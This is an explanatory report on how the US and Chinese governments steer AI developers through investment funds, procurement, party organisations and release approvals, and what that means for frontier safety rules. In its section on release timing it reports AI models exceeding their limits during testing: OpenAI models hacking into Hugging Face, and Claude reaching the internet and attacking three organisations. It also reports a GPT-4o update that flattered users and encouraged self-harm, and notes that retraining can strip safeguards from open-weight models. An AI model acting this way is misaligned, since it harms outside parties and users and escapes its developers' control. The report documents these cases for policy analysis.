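# How Governments Steer AI Companies, and What This Does to Safety and Release Decisions

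## How governments steer technology firms and what frontier safety rules ask of them

Governments have long shaped what private companies build and sell by taking shares in them, buying from them, placing officials or party members inside them, and deciding which products may go on the market. They now use all of these methods on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). The stakes are highest for companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, because such a model might help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws aimed at harm of this kind. It is unclear whether a government's influence over a developer helps these laws work.

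A government with power over an AI developer may push it towards safety, speed, secrecy or political loyalty, and sometimes towards several of these in a single document. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Donald Trump told agencies to develop a test of how capable AI models are in cyber operations, which is a safety measure, and to keep the testing process classified. He also rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and promised that secure technology would reach users rapidly in the service of American "global AI dominance". The order does not rank these aims, so a developer whose new model is both dangerous and valuable has to guess which one officials will put first. The order does not mention political loyalty, but critics soon argued that the arrangement left room for it.

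### Four levers and the informal request

A lever is a means by which a government steers a firm. Four matter most here.

- Investment: the state supplies capital and gains some influence over what the firm does with it. The government of the United Arab Emirates funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which built the Falcon language models, as *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025) records, while China works partly through government guidance funds, which combine public and other money to invest in sectors the state has chosen.
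- Organisation inside the firm: the state or ruling party has its own people within the company. The Chinese Communist Party has branches and committees in many private firms.
- Procurement: the state buys, and attaches conditions to the purchase. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's buying, was considering privacy and security standards for contractors whose language models process government information, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).
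- Licensing, in the broad sense of any permit: the state decides whether a firm may launch, sell or export a product. Certain public generative AI services in China must complete a procedure called filing with the internet regulator before launch.

A government can also make a request and leave the firm to consider what other powers it could use. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed and presented the arrangement as voluntary. Less than two weeks earlier, though, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force OpenAI's rival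 Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Commentators disagree about why firms go along. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. In his view, the result is de facto licensing, where firms need government approval in practice even though no law creates a licence. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same verdict, although the two think tanks have little else in common.

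*AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a Just Security essay on the June order, offers another explanation: leading firms gain from partnership with the White House because officials and a few developers together decide who counts as a "trusted partner" with early access to new models. The order contains no criteria for choosing these partners, and one law firm was already urging companies to approach agencies early and position themselves well. Firms can be motivated by both fear and self-interest, but a frightened firm will probably relax once the threat fades, while one that benefits from the arrangement has reason to defend it and keep its terms vague.

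### What a safety requirement asks for at each stage

A frontier safety requirement is meant to reduce the risk of severe harm from frontier models. It may oblige a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) against theft, or to withhold a model that fails testing. The specific obligations depend on the model's stage in its life cycle.

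At the training stage, a developer can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, this filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and similar filtering has markedly reduced what models know about biological risks. However, the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents, and another group's attempt at filtering had little effect on one of OpenAI's models. Filtering may also be of little use where the dangerous and useful skills are nearly the same, as in hacking and computer defence. Requirements at this stage can also cover the training process itself. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an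 era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it now wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, meaning that the model acts as intended and responds to human oversight.

Safety rules can also cover internal use, when a company gives a model to its own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why internal use needs its own rules. Companies often give employees "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let these models run code, change experimental software and start new training runs. The public chatbot built on the same model has none of these powers. A safety requirement for internal use requires the developer to control that access and report it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, sort the information worth disclosing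 into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

Before release, frontier safety rules mainly require developers to test whether a model could materially help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or escape human control. These tests matter only if the developer acts on a bad result, for example by holding the model back, adding safeguards and testing again, or releasing it first to a small group whose use the developer can monitor.

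After release, the developer has to look for misuse and faults, fix what it can, withdraw the model if the fixes fail, and report serious incidents. According to Kwon and Casper, California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a system for reporting harmful events, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent all of them.

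### Why a check at release comes too late, or only once

Everything in the last stage depends on the developer still controlling the model. A developer loses that control when it releases open weights, because others can then download the model's parameters and run or change the model themselves. Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A hosting site can take such a model down, which makes it harder to find, but every existing copy still works and its owner can pass it on.

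Safeguards are also much easier to remove from open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because users can retrain the model on harmful material or delete the code that blocks harmful requests. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining will undo any safeguard, and that developers can therefore only hope to make removal laborious.

There are also real arguments for open release. Outside researchers can inspect an open model, and hospitals or small companies can run one without sending data abroad. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced attackers could misuse them. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open weights itself. Tse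 and colleagues still conclude that developers should set lower thresholds for concern before an open release, because almost nothing can be fixed afterwards.

Release is therefore the last good chance to intervene with open weights, but it is too late to prevent harm that happens inside the company. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a significant security incident during evaluation". Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Neither incident required a customer to use the system. A regulator that waits for a product launch learns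 of such incidents only when the company chooses to disclose them or a victim notices.

Kwon and Casper trace the gap to ordinary product regulation, which assumes that development ends before use begins and that the danger lies with the buyer. Neither assumption fits a company that uses an unreleased model to write code for the next one. The model may also change every week, so a single inspection is soon out of date.

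### Five questions about a lever

A lever transmits a safety requirement when it brings what the firm tests, builds, secures or releases closer to that requirement. It blocks the requirement when it rewards the firm for ignoring it, penalises the firm for following it, or shields the firm from enforcement. One lever can do both: an agency that requires testing and then classifies the results gets the tests done, but may keep outside researchers from learning of a flaw they could have helped to fix. Much state pressure does neither and leaves the firm's behaviour unchanged. Five questions help to distinguish these outcomes.

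1. What does the state ask for? "Security" may mean protecting a model from thieves, protecting government data, or making sure that the model does not help attackers. The purchasing standards that the General Services Administration was considering concern government data. A firm could meet them in full and still sell a model that gives expert help with a weapon.

2. Can the state see whether the firm does it? American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. Under California's law, by contrast, AI developers send in confidential summaries of risk without the underlying test results, and nobody independently verifies them. Kwon and Casper also examined a federal bill that would let officials demand code, data and weights. Officials would first have to know which company to ask, and a model that never leaves the building gives them no reason to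 ask.

3. What can the state withhold? A lost contract may cost a large developer little, unless the refusal spreads. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, the company's lawsuit named seventeen other federal departments and agencies as defendants, a number that *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) links to the government-wide reach of the president's directive. Permission to release weighs more heavily, since a developer earns nothing from a model it may not sell.

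4. When does the state act? Investors have most influence when a firm needs money, buyers when they sign a contract, and licensing officials just before launch. None of these moments need fall during training. The June 2026 order offers agencies access up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other partners. Officials had first planned on 90 days, according to press reports that Just Security's essay cites, and shortened the period to calm sceptical companies.

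5. Which of the state's other aims travel through the same lever? The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration with the power to approve models could extract concessions from developers, at first for the public good and later over speech. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model and refusing it to the other. These are hypothetical abuses, and neither author shows that one has happened. They still bear on safety, because a developer that suspects a political motive has less reason to show officials its worst test results.

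### Written rules, changed conduct and the counterfactual

A government can change what a company publishes without changing what it does. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet obligations under Californian and European law. OpenAI said that its existing Preparedness Framework, the foundation for the new document, already went beyond legal requirements, and that the new document was a public account of the relevant parts. In it, OpenAI describes modelling risks before deployment and using monitoring after release. The two laws may have led to a new document without changing how the company's engineers worked, so the document's existence alone is weak evidence of changed conduct. It could still matter later, since regulators and employees can hold a company to what it has published.

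Showing that a government changed a firm's conduct requires knowing what the firm would have done otherwise, which outsiders usually don't. GPT-5.6 is a partial exception, because Altman wrote that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". The government's request therefore seems to have changed the release, although Altman also had a motive to tell disappointed customers that the delay was Washington's idea. The government cleared a broad launch within two weeks, and the delay made people safer only if someone used that time to test or fix the model.

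Anthropic, however, held back its Mythos model from public release in April 2026, two months before the executive order. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that the company cited the model's cyber risks. If a rule against releasing such models had taken effect that week, Anthropic would have complied, but the rule would not have changed its decision.

It is also hard to tell whether a company's apparently voluntary restraint is really voluntary. When OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, it cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that an upcoming model might reach the highest cyber-risk level in its own framework, and it mentioned no government order. But a company that has just watched a rival lose two products may act early to avoid an order, in which case the government has influenced it without leaving any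 evidence.

The best evidence of state influence is a plan the firm recorded before the state stepped in, or a burden the firm had no other reason to accept. Without such evidence, researchers can compare firms that have state ties with similar firms that don't. This comparison can mislead because governments choose which firms to form ties with. If a state fund prefers companies that already test carefully, the companies it owns will look safer than the rest even if the fund never mentions safety to them.

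## State investment funds and government contracts in China

The Chinese state has become the main investor in the country's young technology companies. State-affiliated investors provided more than 90% of the committed capital that the data firm Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). An investor with that share could attach almost any condition to its money, including safety tests.

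Start-ups that dislike the state's terms have few other sources of funding. Deals with foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture capital in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which draws on interviews with Chinese investors and start-up employees. Tension with the United States drove many foreign investors away, and new Chinese rules on asset management cut off much of the private money at home. Large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent can pay for models out of their own revenue, so state investment gives the government less influence over them.

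### How the money reaches an AI firm

Most of this money flows through government guidance funds, and two recent national funds matter for AI. In January 2025, days after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, China's industry and finance ministries set up an AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Global Times reported in *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) that part of the money came from the third phase of China's national semiconductor fund. According to Wang, the AI fund targets early-stage companies along the whole AI supply chain, from computing power and data to robots and self-driving cars.

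The second fund is larger and covers more industries. The finance ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, launched it in December 2025 to attract investment from local governments, state-owned enterprises, banks and private investors, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). The headline size was up to 1 trillion yuan, but Zhu's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (2025) put the government's contribution at 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), so other investors have to supply the rest.

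Money from this second fund passes through several hands before it reaches a company.

1. The national fund invests in three regional funds, which cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai, and Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Each has its own manager. Shenzhen Capital Group runs the southern one.
2. The regional funds invest in sub-funds, which private venture capital firms usually run. By late December 2025 the three regional funds had signed letters of intent with 49 sub-funds and planned to set up 600, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025).
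3. The manager of a sub-fund chooses a company, negotiates the price and the contract, and buys shares.

The regional funds can also invest directly rather than through sub-funds, and they had signed letters of intent with 27 projects. Usually, though, a private manager two levels below the national fund negotiates the contract with the AI firm. If Beijing wanted that contract to require safety tests, the national and regional funds would each have to pass the instruction down intact.

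State goals seem to weaken as money passes from government guidance funds to their sub-funds. 杨 and 左 (2025), in *地理距离对政府引导基金绩效的影响*, studied sub-funds set up between 2008 and 2019. Sub-funds whose managers were based further from the guidance fund earned more but did less for the state's strategic goals. 杨 and 左 attribute this to weaker supervision, which left managers freer to choose profitable projects over the ones the government had in mind. A safety goal would probably weaken in the same way, since it also costs money.

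Officials can stay closely involved when they want to. Wang notes that some managers of guidance funds ask to see every decision of the private firms below them, and veto or pick companies themselves. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, by Wei, Ang and Jia, cites a 2019 survey in which government finance departments or state asset supervisors had final approval in 29% of the funds. The state could therefore impose a safety condition in many cases.

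So far the Chinese government has mostly used its influence to tell investors which industries to favour. In November 2023 the industry ministry published guidelines that named humanoid robots as a potentially disruptive technology. The robot maker Unitree, which had been fairly obscure, soon raised nearly 1 billion yuan from investors that included Shenzhen Capital Group, another state-backed fund and the delivery company Meituan. By Wang's count, more than 150 manufacturers entered the humanoid robot market within two years.

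### Announced, committed and paid-in capital

The announced sums exaggerate how much money companies receive. A fund's target is what its founders hope to raise, committed capital is what investors have promised, and paid-in capital is what they have handed over. According to Wang, 2,023 guidance funds had a combined target of 10.39 trillion yuan and commitments of 6.44 trillion up to the end of 2024, and the paid-in amount was smaller still by an unknown margin. China Daily put each of the new regional funds at over 50 billion yuan, but Wang found that they had registered between 30 and 47 billion.

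Wei and colleagues used the commercial database Zero2IPO to study 1,849 guidance funds that existed by 2021. Only 26% had reached their fundraising target, and only 34% had made a single investment. Most were still raising money, and the database may miss some deals, so the funds were probably doing a little better than these figures suggest. Interviews with investors suggest two main causes. The best private venture firms did not need government money and disliked its conditions, and many poorer provinces had set up funds for industries in which they had hardly any promising companies.

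These figures predate the boom that followed ChatGPT, and funds in rich coastal cities, where most leading AI developers are, did much better than average. They still matter for anyone who hopes to influence companies through investment. A fund can threaten to withhold money it has promised, but once it has paid in full, it has only the rights in its contract. Many guidance funds never got far enough to have either kind of influence over a company.

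### Why long-term money becomes impatient

Guidance funds nominally run for 15 to 20 years, according to Wang, who argues that the people who invest the money want results within three to five. China Daily reported in *Shanghai fund to start selecting sub-funds soon* (2025) that Shanghai's fund for future industries has a term of 15 years, and 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reported in *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (2025) that the national AI fund has an investment horizon of 13 years. Safety work should benefit if investors do wait that long, because a developer that needn't show a profit for a decade can hold a model back for a few months.

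Local officials change posts every three to five years and need visible achievements before their next review. Wei and colleagues give the example of Guizhou, a poor inland province whose governor, Chen Min'er, wanted to make it the country's centre for big data. In 2016 the provincial capital and a state-backed insurance fund created a big data fund with the goal of attracting at least 100 billion yuan. Chen left for another post in July 2017. Wei and colleagues could find no investments that the fund had made by 2021, though they also blame a shortage of suitable local companies. An investor told them that new leaders prefer to create their own funds because they get no credit for a predecessor's.

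As a condition of funding, officials also require companies to reinvest some of the capital in the area that supplied it, for instance by opening an office or a factory there. To meet this condition, companies shift resources from long-term research to short-term projects that officials can cite as results.

Private managers add a third source of pressure, the redemption clause. It obliges a company to buy back an investor's stake with interest if the company misses a deadline for going public or a target for valuation or revenue. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture capital and private-equity deals contain such a clause, and that in roughly two-thirds of cases the founder is also personally liable. Funds that must repay their own investors have begun to pursue founders' personal assets and to have founders who can't pay put on a national debtor blacklist. Guidance from China's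 Supreme People's Court gives investors six months to use the right after a company misses its target, so investors who might have waited now have a reason to demand the money at once.

The 80% figure covers the whole market, and sub-funds with state money may use the clause more or less often than others. But since the state supplies most of the market's capital, many of the investments with this clause must include public money.

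### What a delay for safety could cost

A redemption clause can discourage a developer from delaying a model. Suppose an AI developer has sold a stake for 1 billion yuan and must buy it back at 8% compound annual interest if it hasn't listed within five years. The buyback would cost 1 billion × 1.08⁵, or about 1.47 billion yuan. The developer estimates a 20% chance of missing the deadline. Shortly before a launch, its testers find that the new model gives real help with cyberattacks. Fixing this would delay the launch and the revenue that the listing depends on, raising the chance of missing the deadline to 35%.

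The company's expected liability, which is the chance of a buyback multiplied by its cost, is about 294 million yuan if it launches on time and about 514 million if it delays. Delaying therefore adds about 220 million yuan, not including the cost of the safety work.

The true expected loss is lower because the company would get its shares back, although shares in a firm that has just failed to list may not be worth much. For a founder who is personally liable, 220 million yuan may understate the loss, because bankruptcy and the debtor blacklist are worse than an ordinary business loss.

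The calculation can also favour caution. In 2021 Chinese regulators investigated the cybersecurity of the ride-hailing company DiDi, removed its apps from app stores, and forced it to leave the New York Stock Exchange. If our developer thought that launching the unfixed model raised the risk of a similar outcome by 15 percentage points, this would offset the risk from delay, and waiting would add no expected liability. A redemption clause therefore discourages safety work most for dangers that regulators don't look for.

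### What the national rules reward

The Chinese government knows that its funds, which are meant to invest for the long term, often focus on short-term results. The *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), issued in January, told government funds to tolerate normal losses and stop judging managers on a single project or year. It also encouraged them to reduce or abolish local reinvestment conditions, and asked for fewer layers between a fund and the companies it invests in.

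More detailed rules followed in January 2026. The NDRC (国家发展改革委), in *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), set out where government funds may invest, and companion rules introduced a scoring system for funds. Fit with state policy makes up 60% of a fund's score, and generative AI is among the future industries that funds should support, as 环球网 reported in *四部门重磅发文,政府投资基金力挺新质生产力* (2026). An analyst at the rating agency Lianhe, 张 (2026), in *新规破解科创投资痛点*, lists some of the ways to earn points:

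- half a point for each new patent or technical result, up to three points
- three to five points for helping to solve "chokepoint" problems, where China depends on foreign technology
- three points for agreements that contain no local reinvestment condition, and none if the required reinvestment exceeds 1.5 times the investment
- five points for patience, which a fund earns by holding investments for at least five years on average or by putting at least 70% of its money into young and small firms.

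These rules could help safety indirectly, since a company with a more patient investor can more easily accept a delay, but the effect is likely to be modest. Wang already observes investment horizons of up to five years, and a fund can earn the points for patience without holding anything that long. The NDRC also bans funds from hiding local government debt through loans disguised as investments. 张 expects this to relieve companies of rigid repayment demands, but the ban is about government debt and doesn't clearly prevent a private manager from using a redemption clause.

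Neither the NDRC's rules nor the State Council's provisions on how funds should choose, supervise and leave their investments make money conditional on AI safety. None of the scoring criteria that 张 describes rewards a safety test or the completion of the filing that public AI services need before launch. In these rules, "risk" refers to dangers such as hidden public debt, self-dealing by managers and speculative trading.

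This evidence covers only the national rules for funds. A city could pay developers a bonus for completing the filing, and an investor could write safety tests into a private agreement. It is unclear whether such terms exist, but if the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax accepted any, their listing prospectuses might disclose them. The national government has a scoring system that counts individual patents, and it could easily add a few points for safety testing.

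### What studies of state investment measure

Economists have compared state-backed companies with those backed by private investors to see whether state money produces growth and new technology, but these comparisons did not measure safety.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant study. It traced investments from 1,863 government funds through thousands of intermediate funds to individual firms, and compared them with more than 331,000 private investments. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, puts the government total at $912 billion over a decade, of which 23% went to AI-related firms. This total is close to Wang's figure of $895 billion for committed capital, so some of it may be money that investors had promised but not yet spent.

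Beraja and colleagues found that government funds chose AI firms that had produced less software than the firms chosen by private funds. By 2023, the government-backed firms had increased their software production by 500% since the investment. They grew faster than privately backed firms, which still produced more in total. The money may not have caused all of this growth, because firms can grow quickly more easily from a low base, and local officials may have known which firms were about to do well.

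Beraja and colleagues also found that private investors tend to follow the state. Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both government and private investment, 71% got the government investment first. They think that government investment reassures private investors who know little about a firm. This could matter for safety if state funds ever required safety work, because a company that had to build a testing team to get its first state investment might still have the team when private investors arrived.

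Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) come closer to showing cause and effect in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*. They assembled data on 415,662 investments and studied the effects of a 2014 change to China's Budget Law that made it harder for cities to hand out subsidies. Cities that had relied heavily on subsidies had to change more than others, so Cheng and colleagues compared the two groups before and after the reform. Government venture investment rose by 0.4% for each extra percentage point in a city's earlier subsidy rate. The most affected cities had fewer new companies, but those companies started with more capital. These cities also gained more patents, more citations to those patents and more private investment.

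Cheng and colleagues also found that government funds prefer mature companies with plenty of registered capital, which seems to contradict Beraja and colleagues' description of weaker firms. Both findings may be right, because Beraja and colleagues measured the software output of AI firms, and a company can be old and well funded without having produced much software.

The preprint *Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation* studies Chinese start-ups outside the core AI industry that received venture capital between 2010 and 2019. Those with state backing later produced more AI patents than similar firms with private backing, although the difference was smaller in regions with more corruption. By design, the sample excludes the companies most likely to build frontier models.

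A firm could improve on nearly all of these measures by testing less and releasing sooner. In a patent count, a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model counts the same as a method for training it faster. Survival is also a poor measure of safety. Chinese financiers told Wang that about 80,000 of the country's AI companies had dissolved or deregistered within two years, and in such a market a company may survive because it spent less on precautions than its rivals. To learn whether state investors make AI firms safer, researchers would need to compare what the firms test, how well they protect their models and which releases they hold back, but none of these studies collected that data.

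### The state as a minority shareholder

The state usually owns only a small part of the AI companies it steers. The law scholars Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, examined 15 companies that the science ministry had designated as "AI national champions" and found an average state holding of 6.17% in December 2024. They argue that the state keeps its stakes small so that the companies attract less suspicion abroad and can make decisions faster, while it still influences them indirectly.

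The paper reports state shareholdings in three of the companies in its text but five in its table, and the average is 6.17% only if all five count. The figures mostly cover listed parent companies, so they miss state holdings in subsidiaries. The ministry drew up its list between 2017 and 2019, so it does not include DeepSeek, Zhipu or MiniMax.

Even a small stake can give the state a say in a company's strategy. A subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile held about 12% of the speech-recognition company iFlytek by 2021. As part of that investment, iFlytek set up a strategy committee that advises on major investments and research priorities and includes at least one director nominated by the subsidiary. A similar committee at the insurer Ping An includes the chairman and Communist Party secretary of a Shenzhen state investment company. Ping An reported that it had adopted all of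 the committee members' suggestions. In other companies, the state holds special management shares, which give it more rights than a stake of that size normally would.

Cheng and Lim report no case in which a committee that discusses research priorities asked about dangerous-capability tests, though one easily could. They show that the state has access to these boards and infer that companies adjust to what they think the state wants, but they say they did not set out to measure results. Their evidence suggests that a company with a state director on its board would be more likely to hear about industrial policy than about severe risks from AI.

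Less is public about DeepSeek, the developer of some of China's best-known open-weight models. Chen counts the state among its investors, while Cheng and Lim describe it as a private company. Both can be true, because a private company can have a minority state shareholder. Wang names several of Unitree's state investors but lists none for DeepSeek. To judge how much influence the investment gives the state, outsiders would need to know which fund bought shares, when, how many, and whether they came with a board seat or a veto. A general statement that the state has invested is not enough evidence to credit or blame a state shareholder for DeepSeek's safety decisions.

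### Local subsidies and lenient enforcement

Local governments also pay AI companies to follow national plans. Shenzhen has set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for AI research and model training, and another 200 million to encourage AI use. Guizhou offers cheap electricity and land for data centres, and Shandong supports makers of robot parts. Cheng and Lim call this incentive-based regulation and argue that it often replaces orders and punishment.

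Cheng and Lim describe the aim as compliance with national objectives, which means building the industries that Beijing wants. A city could use the same method for safety, for example by paying part of a training grant only after an outside laboratory had tested the model. None of the subsidy schemes they describe includes such a condition.

The same local governments are sometimes lenient with the companies they want to attract. In 2022 Wuhan allowed Baidu to run fully driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on who is liable when such a car causes an accident. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them in the city. That year, one collided with a pedestrian, which set off a debate about safety and insurance. Meituan began delivering food by drone in Shenzhen in 2021 but received formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023. Cheng and Lim see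 a pattern of ambitious officials relaxing or postponing rules to win investment for their cities.

A company that brings a city jobs and prestige gains some protection from enforcement, which can block safety requirements. A more favourable reading is that local trials let regulators learn about a technology before they write national rules. Taxis and drones are also a poor guide to frontier models, because a city can close a street or ground a drone after an accident but can't contain a model that people are using across the country. City officials also have less freedom to be lenient with these models, because a public AI service has to satisfy the national internet regulator too.

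### What government contracts demand

The Chinese state can be a very strict customer. Cheng and Lim read the contract under which the company Yitu supplied a facial recognition system to railway police in Nanjing. Yitu had to hand over the source code and technical documents for everything it built for the project, without keeping copies. It also had to return all the police data and delete it from its own systems. It must keep information confidential until the government chooses to publish it.

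Huawei accepted similar terms in a 2024 contract to provide cloud services to the Sichuan provincial government. It must destroy all copies of the government's data when the project ends, and the penalty for failing to meet its data security duties is 30% of the contract's value. If Huawei fails to report a major cybersecurity incident promptly, it must refund everything it has received and pay a further 20%, and the security agencies may investigate it.

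Cheng and Lim use these contracts to dispute an influential explanation of China's success in facial recognition. The economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman had found that firms with public-security contracts later innovated more than firms that worked for other parts of government, in both commercial and government products. They concluded that access to police surveillance data was a large part of the reason, because it helped firms improve their algorithms. Cheng and Lim reply that the contracts forbid this use of the data. They think firms innovate after winning a contract because the state pays them to adapt their products to its needs, and that these firms train their systems on public datasets, synthetic data and data they already own.

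Two contracts can't overturn a statistical pattern across many firms. A contract also shows what a company promised, which may differ from what it did, and Cheng and Lim accept that there may be informal arrangements that outsiders can't see. Engineers could also learn a good deal from police data during a project, even if they delete every file at the end. But Cheng and Lim raise a real doubt about the claim that firms were free to reuse the data, and several industry insiders they interviewed supported their account. The evidence that public-security contracts lead to more innovation is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

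Both sides of this dispute focus on who benefits from the data, and the contracts cover security in a similarly narrow way, by protecting the government's information from leaks and misuse. As Cheng and Lim describe them, the contracts don't address whether a system could help someone cause severe harm, though a cloud contract may have had little reason to. The long confidentiality periods could even increase risk if they prevent a supplier from telling other customers about a flaw.

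However, the contracts impose specific duties, require incident reporting and set large penalties, which is most of what a buyer would need to enforce a frontier safety requirement. Sichuan can charge Huawei 30% of a contract's value for mishandling its data. It could set the same penalty for failing to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

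## Communist Party organisations and special state shares in private firms

A government contract lets officials set conditions for a supplier, but it doesn't give them a presence inside the company when its engineers decide what to test or when to launch. The Chinese Communist Party can gain that presence in two ways. It organises the party members who work at a private firm, and state bodies buy tiny shareholdings that carry a board seat or a veto. In principle, officials could learn of a dangerous model through either route long before its launch.

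### What a party organisation does

A firm with at least three party members must set up a party cell, also called a branch. A firm with more than 100 members has a party committee, which may oversee many cells. Chinese company law has required party organisations since 1993, but the Party arguably enforced this in private firms only from 2012, according to *The Chinese Communist Party's influence over businesses* (Almén and Carlsson, 2025), a Swedish Defence Research Agency study. *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) notes that Alibaba had 200 cells and more than 7,000 party members by 2018.

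A party organisation answers to the party committee one level above it, not to the firm's board, and managers may know little about what it reports. The owner of a small Swedish company in China told Almén and Carlsson that the firm had gladly set up a party cell when staff and the local party committee asked for one. The owner had no idea what the cell told the committee.

Much of the Party cells' daily work is harmless, such as running political study sessions, song competitions, sightseeing trips and blind dates. They also help with hiring and settle disputes between colleagues. Some of the Swedish managers had trouble telling the cells apart from the trade union.

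Under the party constitution, the party organisation in a private firm should carry out party policy, lead the trade union and "guide and oversee" the firm's compliance with the law. In a state-owned firm, it also takes part in major business decisions. Party rules bind party members but not companies, so a private firm can lawfully refuse to give its party organisation a say in business decisions. The duty to oversee legal compliance could still matter for safety, because it gives the organisation a reason to ask about any test the law requires.

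In *Corporate Governance in China*, Zeng (2024) draws on 41 interviews with lawyers and entrepreneurs to show how these powers work in practice. In state-owned firms, the party secretary normally chairs the board, and the general manager is usually the deputy secretary. The party organisation must discuss major decisions, senior appointments, big projects and large payments before the board or the managers can approve them. Interviewees said that the real debate happens at this stage and that the board mostly handles the paperwork afterwards.

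Zeng's interviewees described the party organisation in most private firms as a token presence. Companies did enough party work to pass inspections. Officials sometimes suggested giving the organisation a role in running the business, but most firms ignored these suggestions.

At some very large companies, senior managers lead the party organisation. In 2018 a senior vice-president of Tencent was its party secretary, and the three deputy secretaries ran information security, online media and public policy. Zeng could not establish whether the party organisation had any part in Tencent's biggest decisions.

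### What the published percentages count

Estimates of the share of private firms with a party organisation range from 48% to over 90%, largely because they cover different firms. *Party Committees in the Private Sector*, by the Paulson Institute's former research project MacroPolo, uses surveys by the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the party-led body for private business. Other figures come from the Party's Organisation Department.

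| Figure | Year | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.3% | 2018 | Firms with a party organisation among 3,973 private firms surveyed, including firms with too few members to form one | MacroPolo |
| 73.1% | 2017 | Private firms with a party organisation, perhaps leaving out firms that employ no party members | Almén and Carlsson |
| 92.4% | 2019 | Firms with a party organisation among the 500 largest private firms by revenue | MacroPolo |
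| 1.6 million | 2023 | Party organisations in companies, not companies that have one | Almén and Carlsson |

Among surveyed firms with no party organisation, 84% said they employed too few party members. Excluding firms with too few members would considerably raise the percentage with a party organisation, which may explain most of the gap between 48% and 73%.

Even 48% is probably too high for private firms as a whole. China had 15.6 million private firms in 2018, so 1.6 million party organisations could cover only about a tenth of them, unless many serve several firms. The survey must have included unusually many larger firms. Zeng reports that private companies with party organisations had 569 employees on average in 2018.

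For companies like Alibaba and Tencent, the figure for the top 500 is the best guide. Von Carnap cites expert estimates of close to 100% for the technology industry, but doesn't say which firms they cover. These numbers don't measure what the Party organisations do.

### What companies wrote into their charters

A company's charter, or articles of association, legally binds the company and its directors, so a party organisation has firmer authority when the charter gives it a role. The law scholars Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt searched the documents of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed on China's mainland stock exchanges for charter changes made between 2015 and 2018. The Party was pressing state-owned firms to make such changes during that period.

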